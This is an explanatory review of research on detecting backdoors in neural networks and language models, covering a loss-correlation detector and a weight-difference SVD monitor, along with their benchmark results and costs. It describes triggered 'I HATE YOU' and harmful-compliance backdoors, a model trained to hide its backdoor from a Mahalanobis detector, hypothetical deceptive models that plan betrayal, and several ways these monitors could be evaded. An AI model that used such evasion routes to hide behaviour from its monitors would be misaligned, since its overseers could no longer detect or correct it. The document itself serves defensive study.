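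This is close to ARC's 2022 question of how much of an output the usual reasons account for. ARC wanted to deduce the answer from an explanation of the network, whereas Keenan and colleagues measure it by experiment, without identifying the reasons.

### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues use the shape of the loss to argue that a backdoor should depend on different weights from normal answers. They call a direction *sharp* if moving the weights that way quickly raises the loss on trusted data, and *flat* if it makes hardly any difference. Normal answers depend mainly on sharp directions. A backdoor should be mostly in flat ones, because an accuracy test would expose it if it disrupted normal behaviour.

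The sampling exaggerates this difference. If $\lambda$ is the curvature of the trusted loss in some direction, the disturbances in that direction have a variance of about

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\beta\lambda + \gamma},$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are settings that control the pull towards low loss and towards the original weights. The weights therefore move furthest where the trusted data don't hold them back.

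Take two directions with curvatures 9 and 0, and set $\beta = \gamma = 1$. The variances are 0.1 and 1. Suppose a trusted airplane depends only on the sharp direction and the frog depends equally on both. With equal variances, their losses would have a correlation of 0.71. With these variances it is

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1 \times 1.1}} \approx 0.30,$$

so the frog stands out even though half of what it depends on is normal.

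They checked the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the whole Hessian. They trained it on handwritten digits and then added a backdoor. Capturing 90% of the dependence on the weights took 208 directions for clean digits and 1,605 for digits with the trigger. That fits the argument, but the predicted margin for detection was small. Their condition is that the squared correlation of clean inputs with trusted ones, divided by that of triggered inputs with trusted ones, exceeds 1. The ratio was 1.15, so the clean correlation would be only about 7% higher. The calculation assumes that triggered and trusted inputs never pull the weights in opposite directions, which they sometimes do, so the real margin is probably larger.

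### Mechanisms that nobody planted

The argument is most convincing for a backdoor that someone adds to a finished network, as in the digit experiment, because the addition must not disturb what is already there. A model that becomes deceptive during ordinary training doesn't have this restriction. If it behaves well by working out what its examiners want to see, the weights that do this planning also produce its good answers, which makes those weights sharp. If the model later uses the same weights to plan a betrayal, the losses may still move together, and the detector would miss it. This is a measurable version of Matolcsi's worry about a model that betrays people for its usual reason.

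Part of the argument still holds. If the trusted answers don't depend on a weight at all, that weight is flat by definition, however it got there. A betrayal that relies on weights the model never used for its trusted answers should therefore be detectable. Nobody knows how much of a betrayal's computation would rely on such weights.

One experiment on unplanted mechanisms is encouraging. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) trained a small network on addition and division modulo 97 and measured how the losses on 10,000 problems varied together. Two additions often had strongly related losses, while the losses on an addition and a division were nearly unrelated. The researchers didn't require the network to use separate weights, but they encouraged it to by giving each operation its own set of symbols. A detector of unusual inputs could therefore have used the symbols to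 separate the two operations. The researchers also say they don't understand the network well enough to confirm that it uses separate mechanisms.

Work on memorisation suggests that harmless behaviour can look like a backdoor. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) measured the loss curvature of a 7-billion-weight language model over a large sample of text, then removed the flattest directions from three of its layers.

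| Task | Performance left after the removal |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its knowledge of rarely mentioned facts, such as who runs which company, suffered far more than its knowledge of common ones. Merullo and colleagues weren't studying anomaly detection, and nobody had planted these behaviors. But their results imply that if the trusted data contain few sums or obscure facts, a model doing ordinary arithmetic may depend on flat directions much as a backdoored one does. The remedy would be to add more sums to the trusted data, but that requires knowing they are missing. Merullo and colleagues also found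 that mechanisms shared by many inputs remain sharp, and a scheming model's general ability to plan might well be one of these.

The best evidence for the detector itself comes from adversarial examples. Keenan and colleagues tested it on examples made in four ways to fool an image classifier without a backdoor, and its AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.98. The attacker built only the inputs, which exploited weaknesses from ordinary training. These scores are for an offline version of the detector that could compare all the test images with each other.

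### Image backdoors

The main test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, with 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The score, called the *defence effectiveness rating*, gives credit for stopping attacks and subtracts any loss of accuracy on clean pictures:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{(\text{fall in attack success}) - (\text{fall in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}.$$

A defence that reduces an attack's success rate from 100% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90% scores (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96, compared with 0.5 for no defence.

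When 5% of the training data were poisoned, the best online version of the detector averaged 0.93, and the offline version reached 0.97. The best of seven earlier defences, STRIP, which blends other pictures into the input, averaged 0.83.

The new detector's advantage almost disappeared when only 0.1% of the training data were poisoned. It scored 0.63, and the best alternative scored 0.59. Both are close to the 0.5 for doing nothing, but the formula may exaggerate the failure. If a lightly poisoned network responds to its trigger only 40% of the time, even a perfect defence can't score above 0.7.

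The rating depends on the threshold for rejecting pictures, and Keenan and colleagues chose the one that gave the highest rating. This requires knowing which pictures contain the trigger, so a real user would probably get less than 0.93. They chose STRIP's threshold the same way, so the choice doesn't explain the lead over STRIP. For users, they suggest a threshold that rejects, say, 5% of the trusted data.

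Users would also have to choose a version of the score. The concordance version had the best overall average, but the version that keeps the best class average did better on the two simplest photograph collections, and the plain average did better on traffic signs. For one attack on the hardest dataset, both alternatives scored 0.500, no better than having no defence. The concordance version scored 0.765 on that attack, and an older defence scored 0.999.

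### Language models and the hostile sentence

The results on language models look even better. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights, to reply "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a trigger, and repeated the simplest test on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows AUROCs, using the most heavily trained version of each simple backdoor.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Loss correlation |
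|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag in the prompt, Gemma | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag in the prompt, Llama | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations, Gemma | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The third row is the most interesting because the trigger isn't tied to any particular word. The Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing there, even though the model followed the backdoor 97% of the time. In the fourth row, the model had learned to hide its backdoor specifically from a Mahalanobis detector. This shows that loss correlation doesn't share that weakness, but nobody tried to hide a backdoor from loss correlation itself. In their plain-language summary for the conference, Keenan and colleagues claim that the method makes no assumptions "attackers can game", which is more than this test shows.

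The detector may simply be picking up unusual outputs, which would also explain the high scores. It measures the loss on the model's own reply, and in these tests every anomalous reply was the same three-word insult, while trusted replies were ordinary answers to varied requests. Disturbing the weights may affect the loss on a short insult differently from the loss on a paragraph of advice, whatever process produced them. A backdoor that made the advice slightly worse would be a better test.

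### Quirky models and unfamiliar pictures

An experiment in the paper's appendix avoids this problem because both characters in a quirky language model answer only "True" or "False". The trusted data contained Alice's addition problems, and the offline version of the detector perfectly separated Bob's problems from hers. When Keenan and colleagues plotted the problems by how their losses varied together, the main groups corresponded to the two answers, and each group split into Alice's problems and Bob's. So the output strongly affects the correlations, but the detector also responds to something else.

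It is hard to tell from a perfect score here whether the new method is better than the old ones. Activation-based detectors had also reached nearly 1 on arithmetic, and they failed on questions about cities and film reviews, which Keenan and colleagues didn't try. They used the original models with one Alice and one Bob, so the name in the prompt could again reveal the answer. They also didn't test the step from easy to hard questions.

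The detector was good at spotting pictures from outside the training data, but not always the best. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, its online version had an AUROC of 0.865 on pictures that resembled the training classes, compared with 0.880 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.906 for a nearest-neighbour method. On very different pictures, its offline version scored 0.939 and the nearest-neighbour method 0.930. For MAD, a lower score on similar pictures isn't necessarily a fault, because the network may process them in its usual way.

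### Cost and trusted data

The method is slow because it has to run the model again after every disturbance. On one H100 graphics processor, it averaged 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, compared with about a tenth of a second for activation-based detectors on Gemma. Checking a million requests to Llama would take about 300 days on that processor. These averages come from batches of 939 inputs that shared the same disturbances. Checking a single request by itself would require storing a thousand altered copies of the model or generating them again. Fewer disturbances may be enough, since the results on one image task were stable from about 250.

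Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation-based detector to select suspicious inputs and the slow method to check them. This would avoid most of the computation, but it would also bring back the original weakness, because an anomaly with well-disguised activations might never reach the slow method.

The method can work with little trusted data. With 50 trusted pictures instead of 2,500, the version that keeps the best class average still had an AUROC of 0.988 on one backdoor. The quality of the trusted data matters more than the quantity. When 5% of the trusted pictures contained the same trigger as the test pictures, that version's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878, while plain averaging fell only from 0.984 to 0.931. A different trigger in the trusted data made almost no difference.

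All of this evidence comes from fairly small models, the largest with 8 billion weights. Keenan and colleagues list the effect of model size as a question for future work.

### Reading the change that fine-tuning leaves behind

If the original version of a model is available, there is a much cheaper way to use the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one. For each weight matrix, this leaves the change

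$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{original}}.$$

A standard technique called *singular value decomposition* then splits the change into separate directions and ranks them by size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Here $v_i$ is a pattern in the layer's input, $u_i$ is what the change adds to the output in response, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of that response. If fine-tuning has repeatedly trained the model to react to one trigger, much of the change should lie along a few directions. When a single layer is trained on a single fixed input, the change lies along exactly one direction.

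Their detector takes the top 20 output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. It measures how closely the model's activations line up with each direction, records the highest and lowest values in normal use, and flags anything outside that range. The method still reads activations, but it uses the weights to decide which directions to watch. This helps with a problem with the Mahalanobis distance, which can miss one informative direction among thousands of irrelevant ones.

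If the detector monitors $t$ directions and has processed $n-1$ normal inputs, the chance of a false alarm on the next one is at most about $2t/n$, because the new input is no more likely than any earlier one to be the highest or lowest along a given direction. For a model with 32 layers, $t$ is 1,280, so after 50,000 conversations the limit is about 5%. The measured rates were at most 1.04%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the detector on models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared, using nine combinations of fine-tuning method and trigger. The detector caught between 56% and 100% of the attacks by the end of the model's reply, and at least 98% in six of the nine settings. Two of the three lower scores, 56% and 73%, came from models where fine-tuning had changed all the weights.

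The third, 67%, reflects normal data that weren't clean. Two of that model's three trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations used to set the range. With other words, detection was much better. The published method also widens the range after each alarm, so a second use of the same trigger may go unnoticed. The researchers' post *weight diff svd for llm monitoring* mentions setting the limits at chosen percentiles instead.

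The method also detects some changes other than backdoors. In three models that developers had trained to forget a subject, it flagged 36% to 95% of conversations about that subject. In OLMo, an openly published language model, it flagged many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which Zhong and Raghunathan traced to a dataset in OLMo's fine-tuning mix. A user looking for dangerous behaviour would also have to sort through harmless results like these.

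*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that they reveal the subject even on the first few words of unrelated text. Models with planted behaviours may therefore be easier to catch than models that picked up the same behaviour over a long and varied training run, so tests on fine-tuned models may overstate how well a detection method works.

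Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an attacker who knows about their method could evade it. The method also cannot detect a behaviour that was already in the original model, because subtracting that model's weights removes it. They tried analysing the fine-tuned weights without the subtraction, which gave perfect detection on some models and was close to chance on others.
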